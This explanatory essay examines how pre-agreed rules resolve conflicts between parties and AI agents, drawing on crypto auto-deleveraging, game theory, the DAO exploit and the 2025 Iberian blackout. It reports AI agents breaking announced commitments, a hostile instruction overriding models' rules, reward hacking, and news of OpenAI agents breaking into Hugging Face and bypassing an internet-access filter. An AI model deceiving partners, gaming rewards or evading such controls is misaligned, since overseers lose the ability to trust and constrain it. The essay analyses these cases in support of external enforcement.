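Suppose trader A deposits $100 and bets that the price of ten coins will rise from $100 each. Trader B takes the other side of the bet for six coins and trader C for four. A's deposit would be used up at $90, but the price drops straight to $80 before the exchange can act. A now owes $200 and has only $100, a shortfall of $10 a coin. The exchange's insurance fund has $40, which covers the shortfall on four coins. For the other six, the exchange closes winning bets at $90, the lowest price A's deposit can cover.

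The exchange ranks the winning traders to decide whose bet to close first. A common formula multiplies each trader's return on the deposit by their leverage, which is the size of the bet divided by the deposit. B put down $60 for a bet of $600 and is $120 ahead, so the return is 200 per cent, the leverage is 10 and the score is 2 × 10 = 20. C put down $200 for a bet of $400 and is $80 ahead, so the return is 40 per cent, the leverage is 2 and the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The exchange therefore closes B's bet first.

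| | B's profit | C's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A could pay in full | $120 | $80 | $200 |
| Automatic deleveraging | $60 | $80 | $140 |
| Same percentage cut for both | $84 | $56 | $140 |

The last row shows an alternative in the rules of some clearing houses for ordinary futures, where all winners lose the same share of their gains. Neither method creates money. Automatic deleveraging concentrates the loss on a few traders, which leaves the others undisturbed and discourages very large bets on small deposits.

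Forced closure is hardest on people who took a position only for protection. B, for example, may own six coins and have taken the other side of A's bet only to guard against a fall in price. After the exchange closes that position, B still has the coins but no protection, and loses $6 for every further dollar that the price drops. American traders raised the same problem in 2010, when they objected to cancellations that removed one half of a balanced position. If the price recovers instead, B benefits from the closure. At $95, the bet would have been worth only $30, and B received $60.

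The automatic deleveraging rule had its largest test on 10 and 11 October 2025. After President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, crypto prices fell so quickly that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of losing positions in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Binance and Hyperliquid were among the exchanges that then closed profitable positions as well. The $19 billion covers the positions of traders whose deposits had run short, and doesn't include what winning traders lost through automatic deleveraging.

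Traders could not have negotiated a substitute for the rule that night, because prices were changing by the second and most of them didn't know one another's names. Several exchanges show customers roughly where they stand in the queue, so a trader can move down it by adding to the deposit or closing part of the bet. But the trader can't know in advance how large the shortfall will be, and therefore how far down the queue the exchange will go.

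## What makes the parties keep to a rule that goes against them?

A crypto trader can't refuse automatic deleveraging, because the exchange closes the position itself. The battery's owners have no equivalent body to enforce their rule. They agreed in January that keeping a reserve takes priority when the battery is below half charge. But on an evening when electricity is expensive, the owner of the cost agent would earn more by sending the discharge command anyway, and might be tempted to do so even if they agreed to the rule in good faith.

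### When a rule is best to announce but not to follow

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the rule-maker's temptation with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it would rather protect them than let them flood. Suppose 100 families each value a house by the river at €10,000 more than one elsewhere. Flood defences cost €3 million, and without them the families would lose €5 million.

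| Outcome | Value of living by the river | Defences | Flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Families build, government protects them | €1m | −€3m | 0 | −€2m |
| Families build, government does nothing | €1m | 0 | −€5m | −€4m |

The government does best to announce that it will never build defences. A family that believed this would compare a gain of €10,000 with a loss of €50,000 and stay away. But once the houses are there, defences save €2 million, so the government will build them. The families can work this out in advance, so the announcement doesn't deter them. Economists call this time inconsistency. The best rule to announce may not be the best rule to follow once other people have acted on what they expect.

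Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would discourage future inventors.

Kydland and Prescott state the general problem for two periods. People make decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, the government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $S$ measures how well society does. People try to foresee the later policy, so $x_1$ depends partly on $\pi_2$. The best later policy to announce at the start satisfies

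$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

The term with the square brackets is the policy's effect through decisions people made earlier because they expected it. By the second period those decisions are in the past, so a government that decides afresh leaves this term out and usually picks a different policy. This can happen even when the government is sensible, farsighted and honest.

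The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose it gives each of its AI agents a daily computing budget and announces that none will get more. One agent then uses up its budget with a valuable report nine-tenths finished. Paying for the last tenth would now cost the company less than wasting the work already done. But if the company always pays, the departments that run the agents have no reason to economise.

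Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and a delay of perhaps two years before any change takes effect, except in emergencies. The battery agreement also delays changes, until the following month. The emergency exception has to be narrow, or the owners will claim an emergency every evening that prices are high.

### Rules that hold by themselves

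Some rules need no enforcement. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and may crash. In the table, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers approaching each other can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Once they have chosen the same side, neither wants to change, so the rule is self-enforcing. Two aircraft on a collision course are in much the same position.

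The battery rule is different. Suppose it favours each owner about equally often over a year, and an owner who breaks it sends the forbidden command whenever the rule goes against them.

| | Other owner keeps the rule | Other owner breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You break the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both owners do better if both keep the rule (3 each) than if both break it (2 each). But each owner gains 1 by breaking it, whatever the other does, so without enforcement both are likely to break it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for breaking the rule would reduce the payoff for breaking it from 4 to 2 if the other owner keeps it, and from 2 to 0 if the other owner breaks it. An owner who keeps the rule gets 3 or 1 in those cases, so keeping it would then be the better choice in both.

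A penalty works only if someone can detect the breach and collect the penalty, and if the agent responds to it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that the usual theory assumes a rational opponent, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on the wording of its prompt. A penalty that would deter a rational trader may therefore not deter a language model.

Language models can depart from a rule even when they gain nothing by it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models on a standard procedure for assigning students to schools. Each student submits a ranking, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants while the rest apply to their next choice. A student can't get a better place by submitting a false ranking, yet all four model families tested misreported their preferences. People often make similar mistakes.

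One answer is to make the benefit of honesty easier to see. The paper uses a stricter standard from Li (2017). At every point where an agent could depart from the rule, the worst result of following it must be at least as good as the best result of departing. For example, in an auction where the price rises step by step, a bidder who values an item at €10 only has to stay in until the price reaches €10. Leaving at €6 brings nothing, and staying in beyond €10 can only bring a loss. But this kind of auction takes longer than one in which everyone bids once.

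### Being told a rule and being unable to break it

Agents could also promise each other what they will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies five AI agents playing ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces an action to the others, and then chooses what to do, which doesn't have to match what it announced.

The agents broke their announcements much more often in some games than in others. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. These plans are text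 that the model produced, so they may not reveal what caused its choice.

A broken announcement didn't always harm the others. In one game, five diners share a restaurant bill. All of them earn 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but each is better off ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their announcements in more than 96 per cent of cases. The copies of GPT-5.2 ordered expensive meals and earned 2 each. The copies of Llama announced expensive meals but then ordered cheap ones, and earned an average of 2.99.

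Some agents became more reliable with experience. In the same game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. But when Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as meaningless. This led to gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and remained after ten rounds. Two companies whose agents exchange promises should therefore test their two models together, because a model's record with copies of itself is not a safe guide to how it will behave with a different model.

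An owner can give an agent an instruction instead of relying on its promises. *Who Decides the Trade-off?* (Yamazaki, 2026) studies agents whose instructions can't all be satisfied. For example, an agent might have to book a flight that costs less than €300 and arrives before noon when no such flight exists. Unless the owner has said which condition matters more, the agent chooses, and it may choose differently next time.

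In 2,956 trials on two leading models, Yamazaki found that a single instruction about what to do in such a conflict reduced deviation from 84 per cent to zero. A single hostile instruction then raised it to 100 per cent. The same pattern appeared with other ways of resolving the conflict.

Yamazaki therefore distinguishes a model's compliance with the rule from a structural guarantee that the model can't break it. He proposes that the owner fix the trade-off in advance and that code outside the model apply it. In his tests, this worked whatever the model's instructions or the hostile text contained. The equivalent here is a controller that rejects any discharge command, including the cost agent's, when the battery is below half charge.

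*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) divides the work similarly. Language models propose, write and vote, while ordinary code detects deadlocks and checks messages before they go out. Code also determines whether the other side accepts a proposal, by searching its text for set patterns. The result is repeatable, but the search doesn't measure the proposal's quality.

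Enforcement in code also depends on the accuracy of the data the code receives. If the cost agent supplies the charge reading, it can report 55 per cent when the battery is at 45, and the controller will allow the discharge. The reading has to come from a meter that neither agent controls. Agents can also exploit a rule without breaking it, as traders do when they sell early because they expect a market halt.

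### Meeting again

If no outside party can enforce the rule, the prospect of future dealings may be enough. Suppose each owner keeps the battery rule until the other breaks it, and then breaks it every time from then on. After each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. Using the payoffs from the battery table, keeping the rule is worth 3 a round, while breaking it brings 4 once and 2 a round afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good if

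$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq 0.5$. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, keeping the rule is worth 15 on average and breaking it 12.

*CoopEval* (2026) tests this idea on language models, with an 80 per cent chance of a further round. It finds that newer models often cooperate less in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but that repetition, reputation, contracts and mediation can all improve the results. In the version with reputation, partners change from round to round, and each agent sees how its next partner has treated others. According to Shi and colleagues, *CoopEval* also found that cooperation based on repetition got worse when partners varied. This matters for markets and networks where agents come and go, because an agent that is about to leave has little to lose by breaking a rule.

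The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* favours such mechanisms over instructing agents to cooperate. In a system that anyone can join, some participants may not give their agents that instruction, and it may stop working if developers train an agent harder to maximise its own gains.

Repeated meetings can also undermine a rule that works well once. Suppose the owners bid each evening for control of the battery, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. On a single evening, honest bidding is best because an owner's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Now suppose the operator sets a minimum price each evening, equal to 90 per cent of the previous evening's highest bid. Control is worth €10 to the first owner and €4 to the second, who always bids €4.

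| First owner's bid on Monday | Gain on Monday | Minimum price on Tuesday | Gain on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 (honest) | €6 | €9.00 | €1.00 | €7.00 |
| €5 | €6 | €4.50 | €5.50 | €11.50 |

The auction rewards honesty on each evening taken alone, but the first owner gains €4.50 by hiding the battery's value on Monday.

Network researchers face this gap too. Janz and colleagues discuss a preprint by Lovén and colleagues on markets in which AI agents buy and sell services. When the services depend on one another in a simple, tree-like way, the market can match the choices of a fully informed central planner, and no agent gains by misstating what a service is worth to it. But the proof covers only one round of trading, and Janz and colleagues warn that it does not rule out manipulation across rounds.

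*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proves a related result for computer operators who put down a deposit and lose some of it if an audit catches them cheating. A penalty that makes honesty the best choice in one round is necessary but not sufficient to keep it the best choice over many rounds. Suppose, for example, that the deposit is €100, audits catch one cheat in ten, and the fine is 60 per cent of the deposit. Cheating saves €5 but costs €6 on average, so the operator does better by being honest. After one fine, perhaps imposed by mistake, only €40 of the deposit remains. The average penalty for cheating then falls to €2.40, which is less than the €5 it saves.

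Whoever runs the mechanism may cheat as well. If the bids for the battery are sealed, the operator can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was €9 when it was €4, and keep the difference. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) recounts a proof by Akbarpour and Li that no one-step, sealed-bid auction for a single item can do all of the following:

- earn the seller as much as possible;
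- make honesty the best policy for bidders;
- leave the seller no reason to cheat in ways that individual bidders can't detect.

An open auction with rising prices can do all of this under the usual assumptions, but it takes several steps. Agents with only five seconds may have to use a sealed auction and either trust the operator or pay for an audit afterwards.

### When each side thinks the other is cheating

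Agents may all want to follow a fair rule but disagree about which rule is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for agents trained separately by different organisations. Suppose two companies can run a shared battery on a price plan or a reserve plan. If their agents choose different plans, the commands cancel out and neither company earns anything. The payoffs below come from the paper.

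| | Company B's agent chooses price | Company B's agent chooses reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A's agent chooses price** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Company A's agent chooses reserve** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies want to coordinate, but the usual principles of fairness recommend different plans.

| Principle | Choice | Payoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Price plan | 4, 1 | The total is 5, against 4 for the reserve plan |
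| Best result for whoever gets least | Reserve plan | 2, 2 | The lower payoff is 2, against 1 for the price plan |
| Greatest product of the two payoffs | Toss a coin | 3, 1.5 on average | The product is 4.5, against 4 for either plan |

If company A trains its agent to maximize the combined payoff and company B trains its agent to seek an equal split, both may earn nothing. Retaliation can make matters worse. One type of agent that Stastny and colleagues tested cooperates according to a chosen idea of fairness and punishes a partner that departs from it. Two such agents with different ideas of fairness may each treat the other as cheating.

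Fairness still rules out some choices. If the possible results were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no one could justify choosing the second by a principle that treats both sides alike, because it has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower minimum. In a symmetrical game, with results of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial principle. It is harder to choose when the results are lopsided but defensible.

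Stastny and colleagues found that agents cooperated more when they could follow several ideas of fairness and look for one that both sides accept. But others can exploit this flexibility. If company B knows A's agent will accept an equal split whenever B insists, B has a reason to build an agent that accepts nothing else. An agent that never gives way can't be exploited this way, but it will fail to reach agreement with another like itself.

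The companies can avoid the problem by choosing the plan themselves beforehand. If they can also exchange money, they could adopt the price plan and have A pay B 1.5, which leaves each with 2.5. Both then do better than under the reserve plan, provided B can rely on A to pay.

### Pledges to pause

Companies that build AI models face similar temptations. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It did so to keep development from slowing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

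This is the prisoner's dilemma from the battery table. A company that pauses while its rivals continue bears the disadvantage alone, and may not make the world much safer. It is also a case of time inconsistency, since the pledge was easy to make while the pause was hypothetical and became harder to keep as competition grew. Anthropic had written the pledge itself and could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

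OpenAI twice paused some of its model training after incidents involving its agents. In July 2026 a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident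 that it had further safeguards.

A pledge that a company can rewrite is therefore weak protection when keeping it becomes expensive, but a company may still pause without a pledge. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks in August, six months after dropping its pledge. OpenAI's pauses came only after its agents had caused trouble, when stopping may have been in its own interest. A binding pledge matters most before an incident, when the company knows what stopping would cost but not how serious the danger is.

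None of this tests a rule for settling conflicts at machine speed. Managers made these decisions over days or weeks, and each company could stop its own work without having to settle a dispute with another company. The filter that the agent got past in September is more relevant because it was a restriction outside the model. A battery controller that rejects forbidden commands is likewise useful only if the agents have no other way to reach the battery.

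## What happens when a conflict arises that the rule did not foresee?

A controller that blocks forbidden commands enforces the rule as written, even in a situation for which its owners would have written a different rule. For example, if the rule puts reserves first whenever the battery is below half charge, the controller will keep charging a battery that overheats at 45 per cent.

The owners could add a line about temperature, but the rule would still not cover flooding, a faulty meter, or whatever else goes wrong next year. Research on incomplete contracts explains why adding lines never covers every case.

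### Why nobody writes a complete rule

A complete contract would specify what each party must do and what each receives in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) collect the reasons economists and lawyers have given for people not writing such contracts, and argue that most of these reasons also apply to the goals engineers give AI systems.

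Some conflicts go unforeseen partly because the people who write the rules can't think of everything. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

People may also foresee a situation but be unable to describe it precisely. The battery's owners might agree that charging should stop "if it becomes dangerous", but a controller can only test for things like temperature and smoke. A precise description is also useless if whoever applies the rule can't verify that the situation has occurred. Both owners may know that the reserve agent is exaggerating the risk of an outage, yet be unable to prove it to an arbitrator.

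Some gaps are deliberate. Drafting takes effort, so the parties may leave out unlikely cases, wait until they know more, or count on a court to fill in the rest. A party may also keep quiet for its own advantage. For example, if the cost agent's owner knows the battery's cooling system is weak, asking for a clause about overheating would reveal the weakness and might lower the price of the owner's share.

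A longer rule helps with cases that people skipped to save effort, but not with cases they can't imagine, describe or verify. Someone has to decide those, so Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) asked who should have the right to decide. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the answer, it should go to the party whose own preparations, which no contract can specify, do more to raise the parties' joint profit.

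Suppose the reserve agent's owner could spend €20,000 on learning more about the battery, and that this knowledge would be worth €30,000 when something unforeseen happens. The cost agent's owner could spend €5,000 on a preparation worth €8,000. Whichever owner has the right to decide keeps the whole benefit of preparing, while the other has to bargain for permission and ends up with half.

| Who decides unforeseen cases | Reserve owner's preparation | Cost owner's preparation | Joint gain |
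|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve owner | Brings €30,000, so goes ahead | Brings €4,000, so doesn't happen | €10,000 |
| Cost owner | Brings €15,000, so doesn't happen | Brings €8,000, so goes ahead | €3,000 |

The reserve owner should decide, and the two can reach this conclusion without listing a single unforeseen case.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the same theory to AI agents that shop or book travel through a customer's account on a website. If the website may block any agent, customers and developers have little reason to invest in agents that work well there. If customers may admit any agent, the website and its other users face security risks that the developer doesn't bear. Zhang and Xu propose giving agents that pass agreed tests a protected right of access and letting the website refuse those that fail. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the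 argument but don't show how large the gains would be.

This theory is about incentives to prepare. It assumes that the person with authority will notice the unforeseen case and have time to act on it, which is doubtful when the decision window is five seconds.

### A missing answer, a wrong answer and two answers

Sometimes no rule applies. The battery rule gives priority to reserves when the battery is below half charge and to cost when it is above, so it sets no priority at exactly 50 per cent. Sometimes a rule applies but produces an outcome that the people who wrote it would reject, as with the overheating battery. Sometimes several rules apply and conflict, as the aviation documents did before the Überlingen collision.

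Programmers can make a controller stop and raise an alarm when no rule matches the situation, or when two matching rules produce different commands. They can't easily make it stop when a rule matches but produces the wrong command, because the command is clear and the log looks normal.

Automated systems also tend to act on a wrong answer when the rule gives none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot, first described by Amodei and colleagues, that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path. A person hired to carry the boxes under a contract that doesn't mention vases would realise the contract didn't cover this case and walk round the vase. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so breaking the vase doesn't lower it, and the robot takes its usual route.

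A new case can also arise from a combination of familiar steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. The rules allow each step, but together they breach the barrier. Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each new action against everything the agents have done before, across the whole organisation. Like Lupu and Sloman's policy checker, this would catch only breaches of a principle that somebody has written down. The proposal is a conceptual framework without experiments to support it.

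### The DAO: a fund that ran as written

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum, a shared ledger on which people hold a currency called ether. In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Investors voted on projects and the program paid out the money, so the fund had no managers in the usual sense. The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in plain language.

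An investor who wanted to leave could move their share into an offshoot fund. The main fund's code sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance, and on 17 June an attacker exploited that order. Suppose an investor has a balance of 100 and uses their own program to receive the payment. When the 100 arrives, that program immediately requests another withdrawal. The balance is still recorded as 100, so the main fund's code pays again. By repeating this, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, worth more than $50 million before the price fell.

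The code did not malfunction. The rule covered the case but gave a wrong answer, an outcome that almost every investor rejected.

The code held the ether in the offshoot fund for almost four weeks, and taking it out after that required a proposal with its own waiting period. The programmers hadn't written this delay with theft in mind, but it gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

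One side wanted to change the ledger and return the money. They argued that everyone knew what the program was supposed to do and that a bug didn't make a theft legitimate. They also feared what a hostile owner could do with more than 4 per cent of all ether. Ethereum's users had always been free to choose which software to run, so they could choose one that reversed the loss.

Their opponents replied that people used Ethereum because nobody could change the ledger afterwards. The investors had accepted that the code was final. If a majority could rescue one large fund, smaller victims would ask for the same, and governments might demand changes too. Some of the people calling for a rescue had also invested in the fund themselves.

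The first plan, to freeze the stolen ether, failed when researchers found that it would let anyone clog the network cheaply. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, most of the network adopted software that moved the ether into a new program from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still held the ether.

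A month of discussion ended without consensus, and both outcomes took effect. That was possible only because a ledger can be copied, so it wouldn't work for two owners who disagree about a battery.

### A cascade in Spain and Portugal

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected one after another to avoid damage. The report *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

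Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current network and does no useful work, but it supports the electric and magnetic fields that lines and motors need. A surplus of it pushes voltage up. Many Spanish plants were absorbing reactive power that day, which held the voltage down.

Under a simple pre-agreed rule, an automatic switch called a relay disconnects a power plant when its voltage gets too high, to protect the plant's equipment. But a disconnected plant can no longer help hold voltage down, so voltage rises at neighbouring plants, and their relays may act next. The times below come mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official findings.

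| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
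| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out why the first step mattered. The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power $Q$ they absorbed was always the same fraction of their output $P$:

$$Q = P \tan(\arccos f),$$

where $f$ is the power factor. If $f$ is 0.98, the fraction is about 0.203. When output fell by 500 megawatts, the plants therefore absorbed about 100 units less reactive power, although the voltage was rising and the grid needed them to absorb more. The loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165 units.

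Part of the damage came from plants breaking rules rather than following them. According to the official findings, many protection settings diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected below the voltage they were supposed to tolerate, and that some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.

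Even full compliance with the rules would have left little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, compared with a limit of 420 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they were commissioned. So the grid could be within its voltage limit while some plants were about to reach the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect.

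The automatic load-shedding scheme is a clearer case of a rule that worked as written and didn't help. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops, and the scheme disconnects customers until supply and demand match again. On 28 April, the frequency fell and the scheme responded as designed in both countries, but it couldn't stop the collapse because voltage problems were causing the plants to disconnect.

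Load shedding can even make high voltage worse, because power lines produce reactive power and use up less of it when lightly loaded. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, makes this point about load-shedding schemes in general. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies that own power plants, paid for the review, so its criticism of how the grid was run deserves some caution, though this point follows from the physics.

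Rooftop solar panels have created another problem for the same rule. Suppose a neighbourhood uses 10 megawatts while its roofs produce 12. Disconnecting it to relieve a shortage makes the shortage 2 megawatts worse. The rule assumes that a neighbourhood only consumes power, which used to be true. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel wants load shedding to account for local generation.

In the half hour before the blackout, the French and Spanish grid operators had also applied a different rule, a common protocol for when power swings back and forth across the network. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, among other steps, and the swings died down. The same steps raised the voltage, though it remained within its limits.

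### Would anyone have noticed that the case was new?

The routine checks didn't reveal the danger. According to Digital Substation, the operators calculated that morning that the grid could survive the loss of any single component, which is the usual test of security. But the cascade involved many losses, each making the next more likely.

The official scale for rating grid incidents includes a voltage trigger designed for slower events than the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a section of the final report, notes that voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded none in Spain before the blackout. This caused no missed warnings, because investigators apply the scale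 after an incident.

The "first of its kind" blackout was partly foreseeable. EPRI describes years of excessive voltages in Spain that frequently caused plants and customers to disconnect. Power Magazine reports that the panel found similar causes behind a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. People knew about the individual problems, but nobody had designed the emergency plans for a fast cascade that combined them. This kind of gap comes from a lack of effort or priority, and a longer rule can fill it. The panel recommends switching reactors (devices that absorb reactive power) automatically instead of by hand, checking relay settings, and making the emergency plans respond to fast changes in voltage.

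Albustami and Taha built a program that looks for such cascades in advance. For each possible event, it calculates the voltage at every relay over the next few moments and predicts which relays would trip. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time the relays take to act. This is encouraging, but they designed the method after the blackout revealed the mechanism. The program also needs data on the relays, and without them it can only classify a plant's safety as uncertain. It would not find a cascade caused by a different mechanism.

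### Could a general standard or an AI judge cover new cases?

Because specific rules can't anticipate every conflict, the parties could agree on a broad standard, such as "act reasonably", and let somebody interpret it. Human contracts handle gaps this way. A worker who finds a vase in the way walks around it because the agreement includes implied terms from law and custom. A worker who breaks the vase may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will also need to draw on such outside sources, because no goal written for one task will contain enough guidance.

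They warn against replacing these sources with a formula. The formula "disturb as little as possible" protects the vase, but the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would harm them. A standard covers such cases only if whoever applies it understands the circumstances.

A capable AI model might do that faster than a court, but it is less clear that it would change its answer when circumstances call for it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave models 20 business decisions with two options each, then changed the context in ways that could justify switching to the other option. Park compared versions of an open model before and after alignment, the training that developers use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was much less able to switch, and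 leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

Park also calculates how hard it is to reverse a recommendation. If a model normally recommends an option with probability $p$, the change needed to bring it to an even choice is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

on a standard scale of distance between probabilities.

| Usual probability of the recommendation | Change needed |
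|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.61 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 |

A judge that gives the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time in ordinary cases is reliable, but that consistency also makes its answer hard to change in an extraordinary case. This is indirect evidence about AI judges, because the formula doesn't show how much a given model's answers can change, and Park's business decisions aren't disputes over rules.

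If the judge were more flexible, every party that stood to lose under a rule would have a reason to claim that its case was exceptional. Yamazaki found that one hostile instruction could make models abandon a rule entirely, and a judge that accepts good arguments for an exception may also accept bad ones. The battery's owners would want a judge that recognises overheating but ignores a cost agent that merely describes high prices as an emergency. The judge would have to check the temperature itself rather than rely on an agent's report.

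Missing facts limit any judge, however capable. A panel of 49 specialists investigated the blackout for almost a year, but pv magazine reports that gaps in the data prevented them from establishing why some plants disconnected. An AI judge on the day would have had less information and about 20 seconds to decide, between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. If Besanson is right that one call to a strong model takes tens of seconds, the judge might have answered after the blackout began.

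The DAO's users had weeks to decide, so a good judge could have been useful. It could have explained the flaw within minutes and perhaps spotted the fault in the plan to freeze the ether. But the two sides agreed on most of the facts and disagreed about whether a ledger should ever be changed. However intelligent the judge was, the losers would have had no obligation to accept its answer, because they hadn't appointed it.

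### Would talking have worked any better?

A defender of fixed rules can fairly reply that discussion also fails when the facts are new and time is short. In Spain, about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. The operators would not have had time to consult the owners of several dozen plants either.

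People facing a new situation also don't automatically agree on what is wrong. A popular explanation for the Iberian blackout was that Spain had too little inertia, meaning too few heavy spinning generators to steady the frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the final report's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. People meeting in a hurry might well have chosen the wrong remedy. Even the DAO's users, who had far more time, chose a faulty remedy at first.

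This reply weakens the case for ad hoc consensus, but it doesn't make following the rule any safer. The earlier limit on unforeseen conflicts, 0.45 per cent of all conflicts, matters little in a cascade lasting seconds, because people would miss almost all of them anyway. When an action can wait, as a payment usually can, a rule that acts immediately removes a real chance for people to notice that something is wrong.

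A fixed rule can also repeat a mistake faster than people deciding by discussion could. The DAO's code paid the attacker repeatedly because each request met the same condition, whereas a human cashier would probably have become suspicious by the third request. A daily limit on withdrawals from the fund would have contained the loss even if nobody had foreseen the attack.

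## Who decides when the rule runs out, and who has time to?

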